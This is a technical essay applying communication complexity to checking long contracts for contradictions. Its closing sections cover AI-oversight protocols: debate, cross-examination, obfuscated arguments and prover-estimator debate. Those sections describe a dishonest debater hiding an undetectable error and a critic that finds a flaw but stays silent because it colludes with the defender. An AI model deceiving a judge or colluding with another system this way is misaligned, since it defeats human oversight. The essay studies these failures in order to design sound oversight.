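Query-oblivious notes have much less advantage if someone can list the questions beforehand. A message can hold 20 ten-token answers, so three query-aware readings can cover all 50 questions with about 1.26 million tokens. That is slightly fewer than the notes use, and the readers know what to look for each time. A written list of requirements can serve as the list of questions.

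To answer questions that nobody foresaw, a system can keep the original text and use the notes to choose a chunk to reread. Rereading one 4,000-token chunk per question raises the total for 50 questions from 1.4 to 1.6 million tokens. This second reading uses both the question and the chunk's full text. But if the notes omit the detail needed to find the right chunk, the system rereads the wrong one.

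## Contradictions between distant parts of a document

Checking a contract for consistency can mean any of several problems, which need summaries of very different lengths. The required length ranges from one bit per chunk to nearly the length of a list of all the clauses involved.

### Agreement with a fixed sheet of facts

Suppose that before anyone checks the contract, the parties agree on a one-page sheet stating that the buyer is Halden Foods, all prices are in euros and Danish law applies. Each reader gets the sheet and one chunk of the contract, and reports whether the chunk contradicts the sheet. As with the arbitration question, one bit per chunk is enough, because no reader has to know what the other chunks contain.

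Checking each chunk against the sheet also exposes contradictions between chunks, if they concern a fact on the sheet. If the sheet and chunk 12 give prices in euros but chunk 70 gives them in dollars, the reader of chunk 70 reports a problem. This works even if the sheet is wrong, because two chunks with different values can't both match it. But readers won't notice the conflict between the delivery periods of 30 and 45 days in chunks 7 and 83 if the sheet doesn't mention delivery. A longer sheet covers more facts, but every reader has to read it, so with 100 readers, each extra 1,000 tokens adds 100,000 tokens of reading.

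### Two tables that should match

Annex B lists the prices of all 5,000 products in the catalogue, and Annex G repeats the list. Checking that the two lists are identical is the EQUALITY problem, so a twenty-bit fingerprint of each list is enough if the readers choose the hash function at random after the text is final.

The readers first have to put both annexes into the same number format, units and row order, because "EUR 1,200" and "1200 euros" mean the same but have different fingerprints. A language model can do this conversion, but any row it converts differently in the two annexes will look like a contradiction.

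### Required in one part, forbidden in another

A service schedule lists categories of records that the supplier must keep, and a privacy annex lists categories it must delete. Checking that no category is in both lists is DISJOINTNESS, the same problem as looking for excluded products among the orders, so no short fingerprint is enough. With 5,000 possible categories, an exact check again takes 5,000 bits.

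Price lists have the same problem if they are incomplete. Suppose Annexes B and G each list only some of the 5,000 products. They conflict if they give different prices for the same product, but their fingerprints will usually differ even without a conflict, because the annexes list different products. No other short summary works either. Take any two sets of products, and let Annex B list the first set at $10 each and Annex G the second at $20 each. The annexes conflict exactly when the sets share a product, so a summary that always detected a price conflict would also solve DISJOINTNESS.

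In these examples, one entry on each side is enough to prove the contradiction. Schnabel and colleagues showed that DISJOINTNESS is therefore easy for a reader who can look things up in the earlier text. But some contradictions involve more than two clauses.

### When every pair agrees

In a contract split into 100 chunks, chunk 9 requires installation before testing, chunk 40 requires testing before the final payment, and chunk 77 requires the final payment before installation. The parties can comply with any two of these clauses but not all three. Someone who reads the chunks in pairs finds no contradiction in any of the 4,950 pairs.

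Checking larger groups of chunks doesn't solve this in general. Suppose the contract has 100 events. Each of the first 99 chunks requires one event to come before the next, and the last chunk requires the hundredth event to come before the first. Any 99 chunks are consistent, but all 100 together are not. The combiner therefore needs information about how the statements connect, and how much it needs depends on the kind of statements.

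### Several names for one company

A contract may use several names for the same company. For example, chunk 3 might identify Orion Components as "the Supplier", and chunk 29 might identify the Supplier as the "Licensor" in Annex D. Orion Components is registered only in Ireland according to chunk 61, but the Licensor is registered only in Norway according to chunk 88. The four statements cannot all be true, although any three of them are consistent.

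Statements that two names mean the same company form a graph in which each name is a point and each statement is a line between two points. To summarise them, the reader goes through the statements and keeps one only if it joins two groups of names that were not yet connected. The kept statements form a *spanning forest*, which has no closed loops and connects exactly the names that the full set connects. Each kept statement reduces the number of groups by one, so n names need at most n − 1 statements, or order n log n bits. To merge two messages, the combiner pools their statements and applies the same rule.

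With 200 names, the forest has at most 199 statements of 16 bits each, or 3,184 bits. If nobody needs to know which statements made the connections, the reader can instead send an 8-bit group number for each name. Adding 8 bits per name for the country of registration brings the total to 3,200 bits, which still fits into a message. The combiner finds a contradiction when a merge puts two countries into the same group. The summary grows with the number of names but not with the length of the text, so it would be no larger if the contract contained a separate statement for each of the 19,900 pairs of names. *Lower bounds for testing digraph connectivity with one-pass streaming algorithms* (Borradaile, Mathieu and Migler, 2014) cites a lower bound of order n bits for deterministic one-pass methods, so there is little room to improve on this size.

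The forest no longer suffices if an amendment can delete earlier statements. After a deletion from the forest, a statement that the reader discarded as redundant may be the only one that still connects two names. A linear sketch by Ahn, Guha and McGregor handles deletions in order n log³ n bits. Nelson and Yu (2018), in *Optimal Lower Bounds for Distributed and Streaming Spanning Forest Computation*, prove that any method for finding a spanning forest under deletions needs at least that order. Ignoring constant factors, the sketch takes about 89,000 bits for 200 names, while one bit for each possible pair takes only 19,900. The sketch is smaller only above about 3,000 names.

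The same sketch works when each name has its own reader, who gets every statement about that name. Nelson and Yu show that the messages must then average on the order of log³ n bits when the readers share random bits. *Deterministic Distributed Graph Connectivity Sketching* (2026) reports that the length required without randomness is still unknown.

Statements that two names mean *different* companies are much harder to summarise. Suppose the first half of the contract says that some pairs of names mean different companies, each pair taking one name from a list of 100 and the other from a second list of 100. The second half then says that the two names in one pair mean the same company. To detect a contradiction, the later readers need to know whether the first half declared that pair separate. This is INDEX with 10,000 bits, one for each possible pair. The forest therefore works well if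 the list of companies that must be separate is short or is on the fixed sheet.

### Events that must happen in order

Statements that one event must come before another need much more space than identity statements, even without any statements of difference. Borradaile and colleagues prove this with a reduction from INDEX. Their example uses nine bits, 001011010, which we can write as a table of events in a contract. A 1 means the first half of the contract requires the event on the left to come before the event at the top, and a 0 means it doesn't.

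| | Delivery | Installation | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Survey | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Deposit | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second half of the contract adds a single requirement in the opposite direction, such as testing before the survey. This contradicts the first half, which requires the survey before testing. If the second half instead required delivery before the survey, there would be no contradiction, because the entry for the survey before delivery is 0. The contract therefore contains a cycle exactly when the entry for the reversed pair is 1.

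Any cycle consists of exactly two requirements. Every requirement in the first half leads from an event on the left to one at the top, and only the requirement in the second half leads back. If that requirement leads from testing to the survey, for example, only a first-half requirement leading directly from the survey to testing can complete the cycle.

Now let the table have 200 events on the left and 200 at the top. The first half of the contract can contain any selection of the 40,000 possible requirements, because even the full set fits into its 200,000 tokens at five tokens each ("A17 before B203"). A running summary that always lets later readers detect a cycle would let Bob find any bit of Alice's 40,000-bit string, so it needs 40,000 bits, while one message has 3,320. A summary with a 90% success rate still needs about 21,200 bits by the bound of Ambainis and colleagues, and one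 with a 75% success rate needs about 7,500.

Independent readers have the same problem. A chunk has room for 800 of these requirements, and for any two different selections of 800, the rest of the contract could contain a reversed requirement that conflicts with only one of them. Each reader's summary must therefore be different for every possible selection of 800 out of 40,000, which takes about 5,650 bits. More generally, *An Efficient Semi-Streaming PTAS for Tournament Feedback ArcSet with Few Passes* (2021) shows that a running summary of m such requirements among n events needs on the order of m log(n²/m) bits, which is as many as it takes to list them all.

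Identity between company names works in both directions, unlike "before". If A is the same as B and B is the same as C, any further identity statement among these three names is redundant, so a summary can leave out most of a large set of identity statements. "Before" statements can also be redundant, since A before C follows from A before B and B before C. But in the 200-by-200 table, none of the 40,000 requirements follows from the others.

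The bound matters only for contracts with many such requirements. A dense code can list 300 requirements among 400 events in about 3,140 bits, which fits in a message. If the requirements are written in words, at five tokens each, a message can hold 40.

Estimating how bad the contradictions are doesn't save space either. *Vertex Ordering Problems in Directed Graph Streams* (Chakrabarti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) considers the smallest number of requirements whose deletion would remove all cycles. Approximating this number to within any constant factor in a single reading takes order n² bits, because the estimate must still distinguish zero from one.

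The problem becomes easy if the document specifies an order for every pair. Suppose a contract has 20 annexes and states exactly once for each pair which annex prevails if they conflict. Chakrabarti and colleagues note that counting how many others come before each item is enough to sort such a list. Each reader counts, for every annex, how many others prevail over it according to the chunk, and the combiner adds up the counts. If the order is consistent, the totals are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 19. If the totals are these numbers, the annex with 0 prevails over all others, the annex with 1 over all the rest, and so on, so there is no cycle. If there were only three annexes and they prevailed over one another in a circle, each would have a count of 1. The 20 counts take 100 bits. The difficulty in the 200-by-200 table therefore comes from the many pairs for which the contract specifies no order.

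### Deadlines and chains

Deadlines can also contradict one another as a group even when the parties could meet any two of them. Suppose delivery must come at least 30 days after the order, acceptance at least 20 days after delivery, and acceptance at most 45 days after the order. The first two deadlines put acceptance at least 50 days after the order, which violates the third. Whole-day deadlines include "before" as the special case "at least one day later", so they are at least as hard to summarise. If each deadline is represented as a weighted line between two events, such a contradiction is a negative-weight cycle, and *Space Lower Bounds for Graph Stream Problems* (2020) proves a lower bound of order n² bits for detecting one.

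Exact intervals need a much shorter message. If the contract only has clauses such as "acceptance takes place exactly 20 days after delivery", a forest is again enough. Each group of connected events has one reference event, and the message lists every other event's distance from it in days. A further clause about two events in the same group either matches their distances or contradicts them.

A reader who can look up the earlier text could solve the 200-by-200 example with one lookup, because only one earlier requirement matters. Long chains are harder. If the last clause requires Z before A, the reader has to find out whether a chain of earlier clauses leads from A to Z. Which clause to look up next depends on the previous ones. Schnabel and colleagues prove that a fixed-size summary and a fixed number of lookups chosen using only the later text cannot always settle this. With m clauses,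 a scheme fails if its summary grows more slowly than m^(1/3) log m bits and its number of lookups grows more slowly than m^(1/3). They suspect the true requirement is higher.

### Clauses that leave a choice

Suppose a contract offers 60 optional features, and some clauses require the supplier to provide at least one of three particular features. There are 34,220 possible groups of three, and at five tokens each, clauses for all of them would fit into the first half of the contract. If the second half forbids features A, B and C, the contract is contradictory exactly when the first half contains the clause for that group, because every other group includes a feature the supplier can still provide. This is INDEX again, so the running summary needs 34,220 bits.

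That bound depends on cutting the contract in two. A reader with the whole contract and unlimited computing time could work out whether it is consistent and send the answer as one bit. Dell and van Melkebeek (2010), in *Satisfiability Allows No Nontrivial Sparsification Unless The Polynomial-Time Hierarchy Collapses*, study a reader who has the whole text but limited time. The text consists of rules about n yes-or-no facts. Each rule requires at least one of d conditions to hold, and each condition is a fact or its negation. *Satisfiability* is the problem of deciding whether any combination of yes-or-no values for the facts satisfies all the rules.

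The reader's computing time must stay below some fixed power of the text's length. The reader may consult a helper who has unlimited computing power but hasn't seen the text, and only the bits sent to the helper count. The reader can always send one bit for each possible rule, which takes order n^d bits. By the theorem, for d ≥ 3 and any ε > 0, no method works with only order n^(d−ε) bits unless coNP is contained in NP/poly. Roughly, this exception would mean that every unsatisfiable set of rules has a short proof of unsatisfiability that a fast program could check, given a hint that depends only on the text's length. Most complexity theorists consider that unlikely.

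The helper may reply at any length and over many rounds, so the result covers much more than rewriting the contract as a shorter equivalent. But it describes growth as n increases, so it doesn't give a number of bits for 60 features. It also doesn't apply to d = 2, where the reader can solve the problem quickly and send just the answer.

Small changes in what the rules say can make them far easier to summarise. Suppose each clause requires *exactly* one of three features, instead of at least one. If 1 stands for a feature that the supplier provides and 0 for one that it doesn't, each clause becomes an equation such as a + b + c = 1. Together, a + b + c = 1 and a + b + d = 1 imply that c = d. If c + e + f = 1 as well, then d + e + f = 1, so a clause about D, E and F would be redundant. At most 61 equations about 60 features can be independent. At 16 bits each, they take 976 bits, compared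 with 34,220 bits for "at least one" clauses.

*Best-case and Worst-case Sparsifiability of Boolean CSPs* (2018) extends this method to polynomials. If a type of rule about k facts rules out at least two combinations, order n^(k−1) of the rules are enough to imply the rest. The result doesn't cover "at least one of three", which rules out only one combination, all three missing. Rules that two things must differ can be hard to check for contradictions even with the whole text. Suppose n deliveries must fit into four time slots, and some pairs can't share a slot. *Sparsification Upper and Lower Bounds for Graph Problems and Not-All-Equal SAT* (Jansen and Pieterse, 2015) shows that no fast program can always compress this problem to order n^(2−ε) bits, under the same assumption about coNP.

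### When agreement in pairs is enough

For some documents, checking every pair of parts is enough to guarantee that all the parts are consistent. Database researchers worked out exactly when this is true for tables. Two tables *agree* if their shared columns contain the same combinations of values. A set of tables agrees *globally* if we could get all of them from one large table by deleting columns and then repeated rows.

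Any two of the following three annexes are consistent, but all three together are not. They adapt an example from *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2020) to a contract.

| Annex 1: plant and carrier | Annex 2: carrier and packaging | Annex 3: plant and packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Lyon, road | Road, pallets | Lyon, crates |
| Turin, rail | Rail, crates | Turin, pallets |

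Any two annexes share one column, which contains the same two values in both. But the three annexes together are contradictory. Goods from Lyon go by road according to Annex 1, and goods that go by road are on pallets according to Annex 2, but goods from Lyon are in crates according to Annex 3. The same contradiction arises for goods from Turin, which go by rail.

Beeri, Fagin and colleagues proved in *On the Desirability of Acyclic Database Schemes* (1983) that agreement in pairs guarantees global agreement exactly when the pattern of shared columns is *acyclic*. To test a pattern, delete any column that occurs in only one table, delete any table whose remaining columns all occur in another table, and repeat. The pattern is acyclic if nothing is left. In the example, every column occurs in two annexes and no annex contains all the columns of another, so we can't delete anything. If Annex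 3 paired packaging with warehouses instead, plants would occur only in Annex 1. After deleting that column, Annex 1 would contain only carriers, which Annex 2 also lists, so we could delete Annex 1. We could then delete the other two in the same way.

Checking pairs is enough because the tables in an acyclic pattern can be arranged in a tree where, for every column, the tables that contain it are connected. We can start with any row of any table. A neighbouring table has a row with the same values in the shared columns, so we add that row's other values and continue to the next table. The new table can't conflict with any earlier one, because any column it shares with an earlier table is also in the neighbour we came from. Every row of every table is therefore part of a complete row, and these complete rows together form the large table.

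Every cyclic pattern has some set of tables that agree in pairs but not globally. The simplest example is a ring of tables in which the two columns are equal in every table except one, where they differ. A set of tables with a cyclic pattern may still agree globally, but checking pairs doesn't prove that it does.

The theorem also saves bandwidth. Agreement between two tables is an EQUALITY problem about their shared columns, so neighbours in the tree can compare fingerprints. If 20 tables, each within one chunk, form a tree, 19 comparisons are enough to check global agreement. With twenty-bit fingerprints, the comparisons take 760 bits, and the probability of missing a disagreement is at most about 19 in a million. However, the definition of agreement is strict, so two annexes disagree if one mentions a carrier that the other omits, even if a lawyer would see no contradiction.

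### Where to cut

In all three lower bounds, for events, names and features, the second half of the contract could refer to anything in the first half, and the earlier readers didn't know what it would be. If both sides know in advance which items they share, the message only has to describe how those items relate to one another. The table shows how many shared items a message of 3,320 bits can cover.

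| What the clauses say | What the message contains | Bits for k shared items | Largest k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names mean the same company | A group number and a country for each name | 16k (for up to 256 names) | 207 |
| One event comes before another | For each ordered pair, whether the first must precede the second | k(k − 1) | 58 |
| Any rule about yes-or-no options | Which combinations of the shared options are still possible | 2^k | 11 |

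One more bit records whether a contradiction has already been found. For events, this summary is enough because a cycle that crosses the cut can pass from one half to the other only at a shared event. The first half may contain thousands of other events, but they matter only if they force one shared event to come before another.

A cut should therefore go where few items occur on both sides, even if this makes the chunks unequal in length. A cut between the technical annexes and the payment terms might leave 12 milestones in common, which takes 133 bits. A cut through the middle of the project schedule might leave 300, which would take almost 90,000 bits with the same method. Before the readers start, a program can find the shared items by searching the whole contract for defined terms and event names. Without that search, the first readers don't know what to include in their summaries. In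 the 200-by-200 example, the second half mentions only two events, but they could be any two from opposite sides of the table.

Tables that form a ring belong in the same chunk. Jeffrey Ullman, a computer scientist who worked on acyclic databases in the 1980s, describes a more general method in which one node of the tree may hold several tables or columns. This grouping can turn a cyclic pattern into a tree, and the size of the largest group shows how much one reader has to take in. If the three shipping annexes are in one group, their reader can find the contradiction directly.

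Sometimes the relevant clauses are few but so scattered that no way of splitting the document keeps them together. If the contract has 300 "before" requirements, they take up 1,500 tokens, less than half a chunk. In a flat layout, the readers can copy these requirements word for word, as long as no chunk contains more than 40, and an ordinary program can then check the complete list for cycles.

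## Proving that a flaw exists and proving that none does

So far the readers have had to find contradictions themselves. Suppose instead that a lawyer who has read the whole contract tells them that chunk 7 requires delivery within 30 days while chunk 83 allows 45 for the same goods. The readers of those two chunks can check this by looking at one clause each. If the lawyer tells them that the contract contains no contradictions, they can't confirm it by looking up a few clauses.

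### Certificates

A *certificate* is evidence that lets a checker confirm a claim without having to find that evidence. In *nondeterministic communication*, a prover who sees both Alice's and Bob's inputs writes one certificate for them to read. Alice and Bob each compare it with their own input, then accept or reject it. If the claim is true, some certificate must make both of them accept, and if it is false, no certificate may do so. The nondeterministic communication complexity is the length of the longest certificate needed.

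Alice and Bob don't have to trust the prover, because no certificate can make both accept a false claim. They don't have to talk to each other either, because, as Roughgarden points out, the prover could write down everything they would have said. Their two verdicts add at most two bits to the total communication, according to Wunderlich's *A note on exact external information complexity* (2026).

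If the contract includes an order for an excluded product, the certificate is the product's number, which takes 13 bits for a catalogue of 5,000. Alice accepts if the product is among her exclusions, and Bob accepts if it is among his orders. If two price lists conflict, the certificate is a product and its price in Annex B. Alice accepts if the price matches Annex B, and Bob accepts if Annex G lists a different price for that product.

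A contradiction that involves more clauses needs a longer certificate. The positions of both clauses, at 19 bits each, are enough for the two delivery periods. If 100 events form a circle in which each must come before the next, the certificate lists the events in order and the position of each requirement. This takes about 2,600 bits, which still fits into one message.

### Why a clean contract needs a long certificate

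The prover can certify that the contract orders no excluded product by writing out the set of exclusions in 5,000 bits, one per product. Alice checks that the set matches hers, and Bob checks that it contains none of the products he orders. No shorter certificate works in the worst case.

The proof uses the fooling set from the lower bound for conversations, which consists of pairs where Alice has some set of products and Bob has all the others. Suppose one certificate worked for two of these pairs. Alice and Bob each check the certificate against only their own set, so both would still accept it if Bob's sets were swapped between the pairs. But after the swap, at least one pair would have overlapping sets, so Alice and Bob would accept a false claim. Each of the 2ⁿ pairs therefore needs its own certificate, and at least one certificate must have at least n bits.

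The input pairs for which both accept a given certificate form a rectangle, as do the pairs with a given transcript. The certificate rectangles can overlap, because two sets with three products in common have three valid certificates. *Non-Deterministic Communication Complexity of Regular Languages* (2008) notes that the smallest number of rectangles that cover all the inputs with a given answer determines exactly how long the certificates must be. For the catalogue, 5,000 rectangles cover every pair of sets that share a product, but covering the disjoint pairs takes 2⁵⁰⁰⁰.

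### When a clean verdict is cheap

Proving that a flaw is absent can still take little communication. A clause that leaves its price blank, for example, lies within one chunk, so each of the 100 readers can use one bit to report whether its chunk is free of blank prices. The contract is free of them exactly when the logical AND of those reports is true.

Even if individual readers rarely make errors, false alarms can be common for the whole document. If each of the 100 readers independently raises a false alarm on 1% of clean chunks, at least one will flag a clean contract about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). To reduce this to 5%, each reader's false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.05%.

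Missed flaws don't accumulate in the same way, because only one reader is in a position to catch a given flaw. Suppose half of all contracts contain one flaw, and its reader misses it 10% of the time. Silence is then more informative than an alarm, because the probability of a flaw falls from 50% to 9% if all the readers are silent, but rises only to 60% if at least one raises an alarm.

However, false alarms are easy to check if readers have to name the clause they flag. A clean contract produces one false alarm on average, so a second reader has little to check. If the second reader wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms, the two together flag a clean contract about 1% of the time. But if the second reader also dismisses 10% of real flaws, the share of missed flaws rises from 10% to 19%. These figures assume independent errors, and two copies of one model may well make the same mistake.

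EQUALITY is another exception. One row is enough to certify that two price lists differ, while an error-free certificate that they match has to be as long as the list. But Alice and Bob can confirm a match with a short fingerprint and no prover if they accept a tiny probability of error.

Even DISJOINTNESS has a shorter proof when both sets are small. Suppose the contract excludes 20 of the 5,000 products and orders 20. The prover can name any set that contains all the exclusions and none of the orders, instead of listing the exclusions, which would take about 185 bits. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a long list of random sets, each containing every product with probability 1/2. A given set on the list then works with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, and some list of 2⁴⁸ sets contains a suitable set for each possible case, so 48 bits are enough. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes a randomised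 protocol by Håstad and Wigderson that needs no prover. If each set has k members, Alice and Bob exchange on the order of k bits and end up with two disjoint sets, one containing Alice's set and the other containing Bob's.

The number of bits a certificate needs also depends on which flaw it has to rule out. Suppose 100 readers each have a schedule of products, and either no two schedules share a product or some product is in all of them. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) proves that with k readers and n products, a certificate that no two schedules share a product needs at least n log₂(1 + 1/k) bits. For 5,000 products and 100 readers, this minimum is only about 72 bits.

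This bound follows from counting the cases in which no two schedules share a product. Each product is in one of the k schedules or in none, so there are (k + 1)ⁿ such cases. For any given certificate and product, at least one reader must always reject the certificate if their schedule lists that product. Otherwise, every reader could have a schedule that lists it and still accept, and they would all accept a false claim. This leaves at most k options per product, so one certificate covers at most kⁿ cases, and there must be at least ((k + 1)/k)ⁿ certificates.

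### Short certificates for both answers

Some questions have short certificates whichever answer is right. Alfred Aho, Jeffrey Ullman and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1983 that Alice and Bob can answer such questions without the prover. If certificates for "conflict" have at most a bits and certificates for "clean" have at most b bits, Alice and Bob can always find the right answer by exchanging on the order of ab bits.

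The proof starts from the fact that a conflict certificate and a clean certificate can never both convince Alice and Bob on the same inputs. So for any two such certificates, either no input makes Alice accept both, or no input makes Bob accept both. In the first case we say the certificates exclude each other for Alice, and in the second, for Bob.

Alice and Bob begin with a list of all clean certificates. In each round, Alice looks for a conflict certificate that she accepts and that excludes at least half of the remaining list for her. If she finds one, she sends its number, and both cross out the clean certificates it excludes, since she would reject them. If she finds none, Bob looks for one in the same way.

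If neither Alice nor Bob finds a conflict certificate that they accept and that excludes at least half the list, the contract is clean, because a contract with a conflict has a conflict certificate that both accept. That certificate would exclude each clean certificate on the list for Alice, Bob or both, so it would exclude at least half the list for one of them. If the list runs out, there is a conflict. With a = 13 and b = 40, the list has at most 2⁴⁰ entries, so 41 rounds of up to 15 bits are enough, about 600 bits in total.

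For the excluded products, a is 13 and b is 5,000, so ab is 65,000, which is more than the 5,000 bits needed to send the whole set. The theorem is still useful for hard problems like this one, because it implies that if a question requires n bits of conversation, at least one of its two answers must need certificates of order √n bits or more.

### An untrusted prover and a random check

Certificates can be much shorter if Alice and Bob may also toss coins, talk to each other and accept a small probability of error. In this *Merlin-Arthur* model, the prover, Merlin, sees the whole input but cannot be trusted (Klauck, *On Arthur Merlin Games in Communication Complexity*, 2011). Klauck proved in 2003 that DISJOINTNESS needs at least order √n bits in this model. According to *The layer complexity of Arthur-Merlin-like communication* (2018), many people believed that it needed order n bits, and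 were surprised when Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson found a protocol with order √n log n bits in 2008.

The protocol arranges the catalogue in a table with about √n rows and columns. For each column, Alice takes the polynomial of lowest degree whose value at each row number is 1 if she has the item in that row and 0 if she doesn't. Bob does the same. Let s(t) be the sum, over all columns, of Alice's polynomial times Bob's. Its value at a row number is the number of items in that row that both of them have, so the sets are disjoint exactly when s is zero at every row number.

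Take a catalogue of four items, with items 1 and 2 in row 0 and items 3 and 4 in row 1. Alice has items 1 and 4, so her polynomials for the two columns are 1 − t and t. Bob has items 2 and 3, so his are t and 1 − t. This gives

s(t) = (1 − t)t + t(1 − t) = 2t − 2t²,

which is zero at t = 0 and t = 1. Merlin sends this polynomial as the proof. Only then does Alice draw a random number, say 5, and send it to Bob with the values of her polynomials there, −4 and 5. Bob's own values are 5 and −4, so he calculates (−4) × 5 + 5 × (−4) = −40. Merlin's polynomial also gives 10 − 50 = −40, and Bob accepts.

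Now suppose Bob has items 2 and 4, so item 4 is in both sets. His polynomials are then 0 and 1, and s(t) = t. Merlin has to send a polynomial that is zero at both row numbers, and might send 2t − 2t² again. Bob calculates 5 from Alice's values but gets −40 from Merlin's polynomial, so he rejects the proof. Two different polynomials of degree at most D agree at no more than D points, so a false proof passes only if Alice happens to draw one of those points.

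A 71-by-71 table is large enough for the 5,000 products, and s has degree at most 140. If everyone calculates modulo a suitable 14-bit prime, the chance of accepting a false proof is below 1%. Merlin sends 141 coefficients (1,974 bits) and Alice sends 72 numbers (1,008 bits), for a total of 2,982 bits, compared with 5,000 bits for the error-free certificate.

In a flat layout, where Alice and Bob can only write to a referee, *Equality, Revisited* (2015) adapts the protocol to use on the order of n^(2/3) log n bits in total. Its best lower bound is still of order √n.

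### Longer proofs for smaller memories

Amit Chakrabarti, Graham Cormode, Andrew McGregor and Justin Thaler applied the same idea to *annotated streams*, in which one reader with little memory goes through the data in order and an untrusted helper with access to all of it supplies notes. The reader draws the random number before starting, keeps it secret from the helper, and updates the polynomials' values at that number as the items arrive.

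The table of products doesn't have to be square. Using more rows and fewer columns makes the helper's proof longer but leaves fewer values to remember or send. The following figures are for Alice and Bob's protocol with a catalogue of a million products and 21-bit numbers.

| Rows | Columns | Merlin's proof (bits) | Alice's message (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 4,179 | 210,021 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 41,979 | 21,021 |
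| 10,000 | 100 | 419,979 | 2,121 |

In the last row, Alice's message fits within the contract's bandwidth of 3,320 bits, although describing a set of excluded products from this catalogue can take a million bits. The proof is about 25,000 tokens long, and a program has to calculate it, because a single wrong coefficient would make the reader reject an honest proof.

*Arthur-Merlin Streaming Complexity* (2013) gives a similar trade-off for deciding whether two strings of length n differ in clearly more or clearly fewer than half their positions. For any W and T whose product is at least n, a proof of order W log n bits and communication of order T log n bits are enough.

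*Annotations for Sparse Data Streams* (2013) lists schemes for other questions, such as how often an item occurs when the reader learns only at the end which item is meant. If the helper knows the item from the beginning, they can point it out, and the notes and the memory each need only order log n bits. If the helper has no advance knowledge either, the known schemes follow the rule above, so the sizes of the notes and the memory, measured in units of log n bits, must multiply to at least n. When the data contain only m entries, m can replace n, but the reader may then occasionally reject an honest proof.

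### When a critic finds nothing

Adding a second prover with the opposite interest makes it much easier to check a claim that no flaw exists. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to supervise AI systems stronger than their human judges. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides who wins. If the debaters have unlimited computing power and argue as well as possible, a judge with limited time can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly in an enormous amount of time.

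In a debate about the excluded products, a defender claims that the contract orders none of them, and a critic tries to name one that it does order. If the critic names a product, the judge looks it up in both halves of the contract. If the critic names none, the defender wins. The judge reads 13 bits from the critic and two places in the contract, so no 5,000-bit certificate is needed.

The same procedure works for any calculation. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes *cross-examination*, in which the defender writes down every step and the critic names one that is wrong. If the calculation is a circuit of s logic gates, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits, which encode the number of the disputed gate, its claimed value and its two inputs. For a million gates, that is 23 bits. The paper assumes that the defender and the critic both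 have unlimited computing power.

A critic's silence is strong evidence that a document has no flaw only if the critic would probably have found and named one. Suppose half of all contracts contain a flaw, and a critic finds and names it with probability p. If the critic stays silent, the probability of a flaw is (1 − p)/(2 − p). This is 9% for p = 0.9 but 47% for p = 0.1, so a poor critic's silence barely changes the initial 50%. A critic may also find a flaw and not name it, perhaps because it is working with the defender.

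### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported a problem in debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano called these *obfuscated arguments*.

One of their illustrations uses a large product of two unknown primes. The honest debater knows from a standard test that the number isn't prime, but no one knows how to find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some X and none above it. At least one claim is false, but the honest debater can't tell which. Whichever claim the debate continues with, the dishonest debater splits its range in the same way. A factor would be a short certificate that the argument is wrong, but the honest debater can't find one. This difficulty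 doesn't arise in communication complexity, which assumes that everyone has unlimited computing power.

In this example, the honest debater might persuade the judge that factors are much harder to find than errors in the proof behind the test. The other debater's failure to point out an error would then be evidence that the proof is right, even though a failure to name factors would not be evidence that there are none. But Barnes and Christiano found that in the physics debates, obfuscated arguments looked much like honest ones. Both were long, and a single false step could ruin either. They wrote out less than half of one honest argument and already had about 30 steps. To favour the honest debater, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step, which they thought was probably unreasonable. Confidence in the whole argument falls as steps are added, just as it does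 with 100 readers' reports. If each of 30 steps is right with probability 0.96, independently, all of them are right with probability 0.29.

They concluded that if the debaters have limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only what they could verify with that power. Debate then reaches only the complexity class MA, which is far short of PSPACE. MA is the class of problems for which an untrusted proof and a fast randomised check are enough.

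### Debates for debaters with limited power

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2024, avoids obfuscation by making the debaters write out the complete argument in steps a person could judge. An honest debater can then win with a reasonable amount of computing. But as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a calculation that is short for an AI system may be far too long to write out in such steps.

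A debate may not need a second debater if the honest critic needs only modest computing power. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows that an argument from a single prover can replace such a debate with the same guarantees. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) constructs single-prover protocols for calculations that rely on outside judgments. One version works only for calculations whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of those judgments are wrong.

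*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which the critic, called the estimator, doesn't have to locate the flaw. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one for the next round, trying to show that its probability is too high or too low. A person judges the last subclaim, and the prover's reward grows with the estimator's error. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false but neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a probability of 90%. The prover will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only ten percentage points, so the prover gains little.

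The paper proves that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than a dishonest prover can limit the prover's average gain in this way. However, the computing power required in the proof grows with a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a step. That factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so each step can have only a few.

An honest prover with a true claim is guaranteed to win only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some small number ρ. Chen, Li and Xun found an error in an earlier version of the main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. The July 2026 version corrects it.

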